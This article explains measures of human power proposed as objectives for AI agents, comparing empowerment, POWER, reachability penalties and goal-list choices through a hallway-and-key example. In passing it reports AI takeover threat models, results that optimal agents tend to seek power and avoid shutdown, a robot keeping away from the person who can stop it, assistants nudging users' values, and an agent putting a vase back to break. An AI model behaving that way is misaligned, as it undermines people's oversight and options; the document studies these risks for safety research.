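# Measuring human power as an objective for AI agents

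## What it means to make human power an AI agent's objective

In AI research, human power can mean a person's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes they might come to want. An AI agent is a program that chooses one action after another in pursuit of an objective, usually a task or a score. A small body of work proposes making human power the objective, so that the agent acts to increase, or at least preserve, people's ability to achieve whatever they turn out to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, support this objective on the grounds that people losing power to AI systems is one of the main dangers in AI safety, and that people need to be able to pursue diverse goals to live well. Both reasons need considerable argument, and neither is much use to an engineer without a way to measure how much power a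 person has.

### A hallway, four rooms and one key

Suppose a person is in a hallway that leads to four rooms. The person can enter two of them directly. The other two are behind a locked door, and only a robot has the key. The robot does not know which room the person wants, and the person may not have decided yet.

This scene illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the person and the robot are, whether the door is locked and who has the key. Actions are what each of them can do in that state, such as walking, waiting or turning the key. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Actions do not always work, so transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is. For example, if the robot turns the key, the door might open with probability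 0.95 and the lock might jam with probability 0.05. The agent's world model consists of the possible states, the available actions and the transition probabilities. A separate human behaviour model describes how a person would act if they had a given goal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take both models as given and ask what the agent should do with them.

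Discounting makes later results count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, a goal that the person reaches after ten steps counts about 0.90 instead of 1. With a factor of 0.9, it counts about 0.35. The discount factor therefore largely determines how much weight the agent gives to slow plans.

The last term is the bit, a unit of choice. Someone who can get either of two things with certainty has one bit of choice, and each doubling of the options adds another bit, so eight certain options make three bits. In general, *k* certain options make log₂ *k* bits, the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *k*. On this scale, a person gains as much by going from 100 options to 200 as by going from one to two.

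The value of the key depends on more than the number of rooms it lets the person reach. The person might take a wrong turn, the lock might jam, or someone in a back room might have good reason to want the door shut. Designers have to decide how each of these possibilities changes the key's value.

### Serving a reward, a goal or an ability

Designers ordinarily give such a robot a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the robot looks for the policy with the largest expected total. Suppose the designer thinks people want the kitchen, one of the two open rooms, and awards a point whenever the person gets there. This works for people who want the kitchen, but if the person wants the study behind the door, the robot has no reason to use the key. If people with fewer alternatives wander into the kitchen more often, the robot even has a reason to keep the door shut, and a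 more capable robot would be better at doing so. Heitzig and Potham count over-optimising a misaligned reward, one that departs from what people care about, among the ways AI could disempower humans.

Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, try to fix this by not specifying the reward in advance. The person and the agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The agent starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each, watches what the person does, and raises the probabilities of the goals that would explain the behaviour. If the person steps towards the locked door, the back rooms become a more likely goal, so the robot gets out the key. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that the agent can settle on a wrong goal if the true one is missing from the list, or if people err in ways that its model of human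 behaviour does not allow for. Heitzig and Potham have a more basic worry, that more watching does not always help, because human goals change and the same behaviour can fit several of them.

A robot built to increase human power estimates how much more its actions would let a person do, without guessing the person's goal. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal wrongly concludes that they want B and opens it. A robot that considers the person's abilities opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Even in this simple case, counting open doors is not enough to measure power. Du and colleagues also describe a corridor full of heavy objects, where a robot could either clear a path or carry the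 person to the far end. Clearing a path lets the person move themselves, and the robot doesn't need to know their destination, as it would to carry them.

An agent of this last kind is called goal-agnostic, meaning that it has no belief about which goal a person currently has. Heitzig and Potham's agent still needs a set of possible goals and a model of how a person would behave under each. Their working hypothesis is that such an agent could be useful as well as safe. However, if the person has plainly asked for the study, ignoring that information wastes time. In the simulations of Du and colleagues, goal inference did best when the list of goals was short and correct. Heitzig and Potham mention a middle ground, in which the agent weights the possible goals by a probability that it slowly updates. Fast updating would bring this approach close to an assistance game, while no updating would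 make it purely goal-agnostic.

### From 2005 to 2026

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began this line of work in 2005 by proposing to measure an agent's control over its surroundings as the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry about the states that follow. They called this "empowerment", though "channel-capacity empowerment" is a safer name because the everyday word means something broader. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains that the agent works out how it could affect the world, not what it is going to do. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani applied the measure to people and offered it as a general guideline for robots, with aims similar to Asimov's laws but no need for the robot to understand human language. Du and colleagues tried a simplified version with real users in 2020, and in 2024 Myers and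 colleagues found a way to approximate the measure with learned representations of states. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham changed the measure from influence over states to the attainment of possible goals, and in 2026 they derived much of the new version from explicit axioms for whole populations. The newest contribution, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), proves how the older and newer measures relate, but does not claim that either is a safe objective by itself.

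### Why power, and not just satisfaction

Most of this work is motivated by the fear that humans will lose control over their future, either suddenly or so gradually that nobody objects in time.

Humans could lose power suddenly in an AI takeover. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out why some people take this possibility seriously. They argue that AI systems may outperform people in many domains and outnumber them. Some systems will pursue goals, and they will tend to acquire money, technology and political influence because these help with nearly any goal. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include respect for people. Bales distinguishes three possible outcomes for humans. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, such as the ability to find food and shelter or form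 relationships. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. Incapacitation is the closest of the three to a loss of human power as this literature measures it. Bales is fairly sceptical because the most radical outcomes require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

Humans could also lose power gradually, without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI weakens human influence as it replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting and consumer choice. People also have a less obvious influence because societal systems need them in order to function. *Position*, the conference version of the same work, explains that this need is part of why those systems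 have tended to suit people, and that it shrinks as machines take over more roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Agent design also has limits as a remedy, because a robot that faithfully protects the power of the people around it does not stop a company from replacing its staff with robots.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that does what people ask would still be a problem. They use "agency" to mean roughly the same thing as human power, which is having several worthwhile goals to choose from, now and later, and the means to achieve them. Their argument starts from the observation that advice shapes people's intentions. A system scored on satisfying those intentions can do well by solving people's hard problems,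 but it can also do well by nudging people towards wants that are simpler and easier to predict, which is often easier. The objective does not penalize this nudging, and the person who judges the results may not notice it, because people can still feel in control after they have lost control. This can happen even if the system does not seek power, lie or misunderstand anyone.

They also simulate a person who chooses 10,000 times among four actions that all pay the same on average. The values the person attaches to the actions drift at random, and with drift alone all four stay in use. An AI then starts recommending whichever action it estimates to be the most valuable, and each recommendation raises the person's value for that action by one two-hundredth of the random drift. The person ends up choosing only one action but collects more reward than without the AI, so anyone who looked only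 at the reward would call the arrangement a success. The person's choices still narrow, though less, when the AI works from the person's initial values and never updates them.

This result is weaker than the paper's title implies. The simulation assumes that recommendations change a person's values, and it is not surprising that a small push in a steady direction has more effect than a larger one that keeps changing direction. How strongly advice changes people's values in practice is an empirical question. The simulation does show that perfect knowledge of a person's values and complete honesty are not enough to protect that person's options.

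Some evidence from actual use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for these effects at a higher rate than the baseline. A system trained on approval would therefore learn to produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues say they measured what happens to a user within a situation, not the user's capacities, so their figures do not show that anyone had fewer options afterwards.

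A commenter on a forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to preserve those options. The summary's writer replied that agency needs priority over other values, and probably needs to be handled outside the usual optimisation, because human values are flexible and have no biologically fixed minimum. The disagreement seems to depend on whether an AI could learn how much people care about having choices before its influence changed how much they care.

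Mitelut and colleagues would keep the reward and add a separate term that penalises lost options. Heitzig and Potham drop the reward, so the measure of human power has to determine everything the agent does.

### The decisions a designer has to make

To build such an agent, a designer has to settle the following points, roughly in this order. The names and symbols come from Heitzig and Potham, who derive some of their answers from axioms and call others pragmatic choices.

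1. What to measure. A person can have a great deal of influence over things that do not matter for any goal, so influence and attainment can come apart.
2. Which possible goals count. A possible goal is a set of world states in which the person has attained something they might want. "Being in the study" is one, and so is "being in any room with a window".
3. How well the person would do at each goal if they pursued it. The answer is the attainment capability, *C*, a discounted probability between 0 and 1. It depends on bounded rationality, the limits and errors that keep people from choosing the best action, and the parameter *β_h* is higher for people who choose more accurately.
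4. How to combine a person's capabilities into individual power, *I*, in bits. This includes the reliability preference, *ζ*: how much more a few surely attainable goals count than many doubtful ones.
5. How to combine different people into present aggregate power, *P*. Helping one person can reduce what a bystander is able to do, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates, so somebody has to set an inequality aversion, *ξ*, which gives extra weight to the least powerful.
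6. How to combine future moments and uncertain outcomes into long-term power, *L*. An open door now may mean a closed one later.
7. How hard to push. Under soft maximisation the agent chooses better-scoring actions more often without always taking the best one, and *β_r* sets how strongly it prefers them. A measure of power will almost certainly miss something, and full maximisation could do damage exactly there.
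8. How to learn these quantities from data when the world has too many states to calculate them exactly.
9. How to find out whether the people around the finished agent have in fact kept their power, given that the agent's own estimate comes from the same models that may be wrong.

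## Existing measures of power and what each leaves out

Several fields had quantified control or options before anyone proposed human power as an objective for AI agents. The hallway with four rooms and one key is small enough to calculate their measures by hand. Suppose the kitchen and lounge are open, the study and workshop are behind the locked door, and the person walks into one room and stays there.

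### Channel-capacity empowerment

Channel-capacity empowerment comes from information theory, in which a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the person's action is the message, and the state that follows is what comes out at the other end. Imagine a friend who can't see the person choose and only learns afterwards which room they are in. If the door is locked and the two open rooms are equally likely, the friend starts with one bit of uncertainty about the action, and finding the person in the kitchen removes all of it. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about the action that the next state removes:

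*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S′*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and *H*(*A* | *S′*) is the uncertainty that remains once the friend knows the state. Here the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Mutual information depends on the person's habits. If the person goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten, the friend can usually guess the action in advance and learns only 0.47 bits from seeing the room. Channel-capacity empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any probability distribution over actions could produce. This gives 1 bit with the door locked and 2 bits with it unlocked, because four actions then lead to four different rooms. Salge and Polani emphasise that the best distribution is only a device for the calculation, so a person who always goes to the kitchen has the same empowerment as anyone else in that hallway.

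Noise lowers the capacity quickly. Suppose the door is locked and each of the two actions goes wrong one time in ten, so that the person heads for the kitchen and ends up in the lounge, or the reverse. Finding the person in the kitchen now leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about which room they meant to reach, so the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. If the actions go wrong half the time, the capacity is zero, even though the person still gets to the intended room half the time.

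This accounts for errors in how actions turn out, but not for errors in choosing them. The calculation assumes that the person can use any distribution over actions, so someone who hasn't noticed that the robot unlocked the door still counts as having 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure ignores bounded rationality and goals, and that it has no way to combine the power of several people.

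Because empowerment ignores the person's goals, two identical broom cupboards behind the door would count as much as the study and the workshop. The robot could also brick up the kitchen and the lounge while unlocking the other two rooms, and the person's empowerment would stay at 1 bit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, in which an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent's channel-capacity empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty for reducing it would then not apply to breaking the vase.

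The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) constructs an environment in which the answer keeps changing with whether that number is odd or even. It also shows that the measure can miss control over a sequence of events. For example, suppose two houses each have two rooms that lead out to two gardens. In one house each room leads to a different garden, and in the other each room leads to both. Looking one or two steps ahead gives 1 bit in either house, but only in the second can a person choose the room and the garden independently. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring influence over whole paths, not just the final state, might fix this.

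The last choice is which states count as different. If standing in the hallway also counts as an outcome, the values become 1.58 bits and 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani describe this as a choice of sensors. A robot that models a person as sensing only their own position will protect only their mobility.

### A substitute for Asimov's laws

Asimov's three laws require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani match each law to a version of channel-capacity empowerment. The version for preventing harm measures how much the person's actions can influence what the person later perceives. A robot that maximises it has reason to protect the person and stay out of their way. The version for obedience, "transfer empowerment", measures how much the person's actions can influence what the robot perceives. The version for self-protection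 measures how much the robot can influence its own perceptions.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The person's channel-capacity empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands beside the person and gets in the way. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. The robot has a reason to block the beam only if the person is close enough to use the gap, and it doesn't need to infer whether the person wants to.

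Transfer empowerment is meant to stop the robot from moving away from the person. It is higher where the person can affect the robot, and higher still if the robot reacts consistently to the person's movements. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn these reactions and use their movements as simple commands. But reacting consistently is much weaker than obeying orders, because any consistent reaction raises transfer empowerment, even one the person finds useless.

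The robot's influence on its own perceptions is harder to defend as part of a safety proposal. In the simulation, a safety mechanism shuts the robot down when it gets too close to the person, so its own channel-capacity empowerment drops to zero there. A robot that maximised only this empowerment would keep away from the person who can stop it. Transfer empowerment is higher in the same area where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall, because the more control one party has over the robot's position, the less the other has.

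Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh the three quantities. Giving the person's empowerment absolute priority doesn't work well, because the robot can nearly always find some tiny gain for the person and would never get to the other two. Salge and Polani conjecture that the person's channel-capacity empowerment would be enough on its own if the robot looked far enough ahead, since a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. However, their simulations look only a few steps ahead. A robot with such a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it can't recognise that a restriction the person dislikes now will be useful in ten years. Computation time also grows steeply as the robot looks further ahead.

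The calculation also fixes a whole sequence of actions at the start, so it leaves out plans that depend on what happens along the way. This matters for working with people. For example, a person might wait to see whether the robot opens the door before deciding to go to the study or the kitchen. Poor knowledge distorts the result too, because the robot can't tell an option that is really unreliable from one that its world model predicts badly, and so undervalues both.

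### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from goals. They define POWER, in capitals, as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average over *R* of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*γ* is the discount factor, *R* is a randomly drawn reward function, and *V\**(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and cannot control its reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

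For the person in the hallway, suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If we ignore discounting, the person's best plan is to go to the available room with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of *k* such rewards averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so POWER is 2/3 with the door locked (*k* = 2) and 4/5 with it unlocked (*k* = 4).

POWER levels off much sooner than a measure in bits. Going from 100 rooms to 200 adds one bit but raises POWER only from 0.990 to 0.995, because with a hundred independent rewards, at least one is almost certain to be close to 1. Using a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that a person who can't have their favourite room can usually find another nearly as good. That seems reasonable for someone choosing a café but wrong for someone who needs one particular medicine.

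POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function gives 1 for the kitchen and 0 for everything else, POWER is 1 whether or not the robot uses the key. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions give maximum POWER even to a state the agent can never leave. They therefore take any distribution and swap the rewards between states in every possible way. If one state offers a copy of everything another offers, its POWER is higher than the other's in at least as many of the resulting distributions as it is lower. This supports the intuition that more options mean more power, but a designer still has to choose a distribution to get a number to maximise.

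POWER also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. As Turner and colleagues put it, some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their appendix gives a version that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example environment has five possible endings, two of which each require one exact action out of an enormous number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy endings scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. In this version, an agent can therefore gain power through learning alone.

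Even a good estimate of POWER can favour a state that a person would not choose. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and an alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the alternative is optimal twice as often. For most reward functions, going through the higher-POWER state is a detour, so a robot that steered people towards high POWER would sometimes send most of them on a longer route than they needed.

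Turner and colleagues studied whether AI agents would tend to seek power for themselves; they weren't proposing an objective. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. They caution that the theorems concern optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. Their definition of power is the part relevant to measuring human power.

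### Penalties for closing off options

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are methods for limiting an agent's side effects, such as breaking things while carrying a box across a room. Both subtract a penalty from the task reward based on how much the agent has changed what it can still do.

Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, define the reachability of a state as the best discounted chance of getting there. It is 1 if the agent is already there, less if the trip takes time, and 0 if the agent can never arrive. Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

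penalty = average over *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from state *x*. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents gains in reachability from offsetting losses, so opening a new room doesn't make up for sealing an old one. This handles the case of the bricked-up kitchen and lounge.

If we count only the four rooms in the hallway and ignore walking time, a robot that snaps its key can no longer get into two of them, so the penalty is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. There is no penalty for leaving the door locked or for unlocking it. Unlocking it also brings no reward, because a robot with a key could already reach every room. The robot therefore has a reason to protect the key but not to use it for anyone. Measuring the person's reachability wouldn't be enough to change this, because the formula doesn't count gains.

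Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It replaces the list of states with a set of additional reward functions and measures how well the agent could do on each. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one reward function per state. The penalty in attainable utility preservation, however, is the average change in either direction, so the agent is also penalized for becoming more capable. That makes sense for an AI agent's own abilities, because it discourages the agent from gathering power, but not for a person's abilities. If the robot applied the penalty to what the person could do by themselves, with one reward function per room, it would receive a penalty of 0.5 for unlocking the door and none for breaking the key.

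The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations of the two on a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is bringing sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, both penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person eats it. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing fixed this but caused a different problem. In a world where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, most versions led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the agent. Comparing each step with doing nothing for just that step avoided both failures.

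Doing nothing is sometimes a harmful baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. For human power, the problem is that the baseline treats the existing situation as acceptable. If the person has been locked out of the study for years, a robot that leaves them locked out receives no penalty.

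Heitzig and Potham's main criticism is that both methods measure what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, rather than what people can do.

### Counting options and valuing flexibility

Economists had been asking how much freedom a set of options gives a person for some time before this. They call the set a menu, and choosing something from the menu means getting it. Pattanaik and Xu published the best-known result in 1990. They proposed three axioms for ranking menus by freedom of choice:

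- All menus with only one option give the same freedom, since none of them gives a choice.
- A menu with two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Together these axioms allow only one ranking, by number of options. In the hallway example, the first axiom makes having only the kitchen as good as having only the study. By the third axiom, adding the lounge to each makes kitchen and lounge equal to study and lounge. Having only the lounge likewise equals having only the workshop, so adding the study to each makes study and lounge equal to study and workshop. The two open rooms, kitchen and lounge, therefore give as much freedom as the two locked ones, study and workshop. The second axiom then makes three rooms better than two and four better than three. The key raises the person's number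 of options from 2 to 4, and the base-2 logarithms of these numbers are the channel-capacity empowerment values, 1 bit and 2 bits.

Pattanaik and Xu were not satisfied with this rule because the third axiom ignores how similar the options are. For example, a blue car adds less to a menu that already has a red car than to one that has only a train. The economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach influenced Heitzig and Potham, objected that counting options makes three dreadful ones worth as much as three excellent ones. Both objections apply to the broom cupboards, and answering either one requires considering what people might want.

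In his 1979 work on preference for flexibility, Kreps considered a person who picks a menu today and chooses from it later, without yet knowing what they will want. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that options that add no value to a menu still add none after the menu grows. A person who ranks menus this way acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the value of its best option under each taste.

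Suppose the person will want exactly one of the four rooms, each with equal probability, and getting it is worth 1. The menu is then worth 0.5 with the door locked and 1 with it unlocked. If instead there is a 70% chance they will want the kitchen and a 30% chance they will want the study, the menu is worth 0.7 with the door locked and 1 with it unlocked. Broom cupboards add nothing, because the person will never want one. POWER has the same structure, with reward functions in place of tastes. Kreps derives the list of possible tastes from the person's own ranking of menus, though many different lists can fit the same ranking, whereas whoever calculates POWER chooses the distribution over reward functions.

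Neither economic measure covers a door that jams or a person who takes a wrong turn, because everyone gets what they choose.

### How the measures compare

The table lists the value of each measure in the hallway. The two penalties are calculated for the robot, as in their original definitions, and are relative to doing nothing. The value for Kreps assumes four equally likely tastes.

| Measure | Locked | Unlocked | Whose power | Goals | Human error | Rule for several people |
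|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-capacity empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits | Any agent's, including a person's | None | No | None |
| POWER | 2/3 | 4/5 | The AI agent's | Reward functions | Only in the appendix version | None |
| Relative reachability | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0 | The AI agent's | Every state | No | None |
| Attainable utility preservation | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0 | The AI agent's | A chosen set of reward functions | No | None |
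| Pattanaik and Xu's count | 2 | 4 | A person's | None | No | None |
| Kreps's flexibility | 0.5 | 1 | A person's | Possible future tastes | No | None |

The last column is the same for every measure, but that gap is harder to fill for some measures than for others. A designer could add up several people's bits, for instance, but the robot could then take one person's only bit if it gave slightly more than one bit to somebody who already had ten. With Kreps's measure, even adding is doubtful, because one person's ranking of menus doesn't show how their units compare with anyone else's.

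Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility. As in reachability, the person either attains a possible goal or doesn't, so every attainment capability is between 0 and 1 and no one can dominate a total by having enormous utilities. As in attainable utility, a possible goal can be broader than a single state. They apply their measure, individual power, to people instead of the agent, and replace the best possible policy with a model of what the person would actually do. Under simplifying assumptions that include a perfectly rational person, individual power is never lower than channel-capacity empowerment. The robot could calculate channel-capacity empowerment from the layout of the house alone, but to calculate individual power it also needs a list of possible goals.

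## Deciding which possible goals count

Individual power is a total over a list of possible goals, so the designer's choice of goals affects everything the robot does later. The examples below ignore discounting and human error unless stated otherwise.

### Goals as yes-or-no events

Heitzig and Potham define a possible goal as a set of states, so in any given state a person has either attained it or not. For example, "being in the study" covers every state in which the person is in the study, wherever the robot is and whoever has the key. The robot therefore needs only one number per goal, the attainment capability.

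Utilities are harder to combine across people than probabilities, which all share a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana's utility for getting into the study is 10 and Ben's is 3. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 100 would change none of his choices, so no one can tell from his behavior whether his 3 should be 300. Utilities with no upper limit would also let one person, a "utility monster", outweigh everybody else.

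The drawback is that goals aren't weighted by importance, so getting insulin counts the same as getting a room with a view. Matters of degree are also awkward to express. Reading for as long as possible isn't a goal in this sense, but "having read for an hour" is one if the states include reading time.

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham gave a point for every step the person spent in a goal state. Someone who spent ten steps in a goal could have scored ten points, and the result would not have been a probability. To prevent this, they required that no state in a goal could lead to another state in the same goal. The 2026 version stops counting once the person attains the goal, so it doesn't need this rule.

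### The coverage condition

The 2026 paper places one formal requirement, called coverage, on the list of possible goals. Every state must belong to at least one of them, so wherever the person ends up, they have attained something that a person might want. Individual power is the base-2 logarithm of the summed attainment capabilities, each raised to the power *ζ*, so one attained goal keeps the sum at 1 or above and the power at 0 bits or above. Without coverage, the sum could be zero, which has no logarithm.

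Heitzig and Potham describe coverage as a very weak form of goal-agnosticism. It requires the list of goals to include every situation, but not to distinguish between them, so a list containing only the goal "anything at all" satisfies it. With this list, the person has a capability of 1 for their only goal and 0 bits of power whether the door is locked or not, so the robot has no reason to use the key.

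### Three ways to make the list

A designer could partition the model's final states, sorting them into groups that don't overlap, and make each group a goal. In the hallway example, there might be four groups, one for each room. Heitzig and Potham gave a partition as an example in 2025, when they required only that every possible course of events attain some goal. The four room groups don't satisfy the 2026 condition, because none of them includes the state where the person is still in the hallway. Adding a goal for the hallway fixes this, but the key then raises the number of attainable goals from three to five instead of from two to four, so the key's value drops from 1 bit to 0.74 bits.

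A partition also leaves out many ordinary goals. If the study has a window, the list can't include both "being in the study" and "being in any room with a window", because the two overlap. It also leaves out anything people want to happen before the end of the modeled future. The designer has to choose where that end is, because life in a real house continues after one trip down the hallway.

Another possibility is to make every state a goal, so that nobody has to judge what people want. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham reject this for complex environments because they consider single states too specific and expect the results to behave badly when someone refines the world model. In the hallway example, if the refined model also records whether it is raining, four room states become eight. The person can still choose the room but not the weather, so their chance of attaining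 any particular state is one half. With *ζ* = 2, each state contributes a quarter, the sum falls from 4 to 2, and the person loses one bit of power even though they can do everything they could before.

The problem is worse when the extra detail applies to only one room. If the model records whether a radio is playing in the workshop, and the person can't predict or control the radio, the workshop counts half as much as an empty cupboard.

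In their 2025 simulation, Heitzig and Potham defined one goal for each open square of a small grid. A goal was met when the person stood on its square, wherever the robot was, so each goal covered more than one state of the whole world. This is simple and worked well enough for a test with one locked door. In a real house, it would make a large empty hall count for more than a small study, because the hall contains more squares.

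The third option is to take the goals from a language model, which has learned from text what people tend to want. Such a list could include "reading in the study" and leave out the radio. Heitzig and Potham expect their simple definition of a goal to make this easier. They note that the method mostly requires statistics about people in general, not data about the person in the house, and hope this will reduce the risk from wrong models of what an individual wants. But neither paper tests the method, and a language model might well produce twenty variants of a goal people often write about and only one of a goal they rarely mention.

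Heitzig and Potham also warn about "convenient" goal sets that lead to wishful thinking. For instance, if the process for listing goals favours those people can already attain, the robot will conclude that everyone has plenty of power and that the locked door hardly matters.

### Counting the same room four times

The bigger problem is that the total depends on how finely the list describes things. Suppose the robot has time to open only one of two doors. The left door leads to a music room, which the list describes as four goals: "being in the music room", "being near the piano", "being in the room with the green carpet" and "being in the quietest room". The right door leads to a study and a workshop, with one goal each. Anyone who enters the music room attains all four of its goals, so the left door scores 4 (2 bits) and the right door scores 2 (1 bit). The robot therefore opens the left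 door, even though only the right door gives the person a choice of rooms.

This mistake comes from adding up goals that a person attains together as if they were alternatives. With this list of goals, someone permanently locked in the music room would still have 2 bits of individual power. Channel-capacity empowerment avoids this. If the person has to go through whichever door the robot opens, their empowerment is 0 bits for the left door and 1 bit for the right.

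A partition rules out these duplicates, since its groups can't overlap. With one group per room, the left door scores 1 and the right door 2. But a partition can still be finer in one place than in another. If the designer divides the music room into four corners and leaves the study and workshop whole, the left door again scores 4 and the right door 2. Amounts of money have the same problem. For a person who can certainly get €1,000, listing goals in steps of €100 gives ten attainable goals, or 3.3 bits, while steps of €10 give a hundred, or 6.6 bits.

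In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that specifying the goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They also mention that the list of goals could be manipulated. For example, a piano company that helped write it would have an interest in describing music rooms in detail.

This is hard to fix within the sum because one of the paper's own axioms requires individual power to depend only on how many goals have each level of attainment capability, not on which goals they are. The axiom keeps the robot from favouring some goals over others, but it also keeps the robot from accounting for two goals being nearly the same.

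Economists had the same problem with counting options, a rule that Pattanaik and Xu (1990) themselves called naive. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, compare several later remedies, each of which needs some extra information:

- Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. This would fix the two-door example, with one group on the left and two on the right, but it allows only "similar" or "not similar", with nothing in between.
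- Weitzman's method uses numerical distances between options. Someone would have to be able to say, for example, that the study is exactly twice as different from the workshop as from the lounge.
- Nehring and Puppe add up the values of the attributes that a set of options offers, such as having a piano or a workbench. Someone has to choose the attributes and their values, and a long list of musical attributes would bring the original problem back.

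Bervoets and Gravel need only a ranking of pairs of options by how different the two options are. Their axioms lead to a rule that judges a set by its two most different members. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most different ways to travel, so adding a bicycle and a car to those two does not increase diversity. They concede that this is counterintuitive. A robot that followed the rule and had opened the two most different rooms would have no reason to open a third.

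### Using the model's own states

The alternative in the appendix to the 2026 paper is to have no separate list. Every state in the world model becomes a possible goal, so the goals follow automatically from the model. Heitzig and Potham begin with worlds shaped like a tree, in which only one path leads to each state. They also assume that a person with a distant goal simply tries, at each step, to get to the next state on the way. If *N*(*s*) is 2 to the power of the person's individual power in state *s*, which is roughly the number of goals within their reach, then:

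*N*(*s*) = 1 + *γ_h*^*ζ* × sum over *s′* of [*p*(*s′*)^*ζ* × *N*(*s′*)]

The 1 counts the current state, which the person has already attained. *p*(*s′*) is the probability that *s′* comes next if the person tries for it, given how the robot and everyone else behave. *γ_h* is the person's discount factor. Each possible next state adds the number of goals within reach from it, discounted for the delay and for the chance that the step fails.

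Without discounting, a room where the model ends has *N* = 1. The hallway then has *N* = 1 + 2 = 3 with the door locked and *N* = 1 + 4 = 5 with it unlocked. If the study also had a ladder to an attic, its *N* would be 2 and the unlocked hallway's would be 6. The robot can work backwards from the last states in this way instead of going through the goals one at a time, which saves a lot of computation.

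The formula also gives the correct result for the two doors. The music room is one state no matter how many descriptions it has, so *N* is 2 for the left door and 3 for the right.

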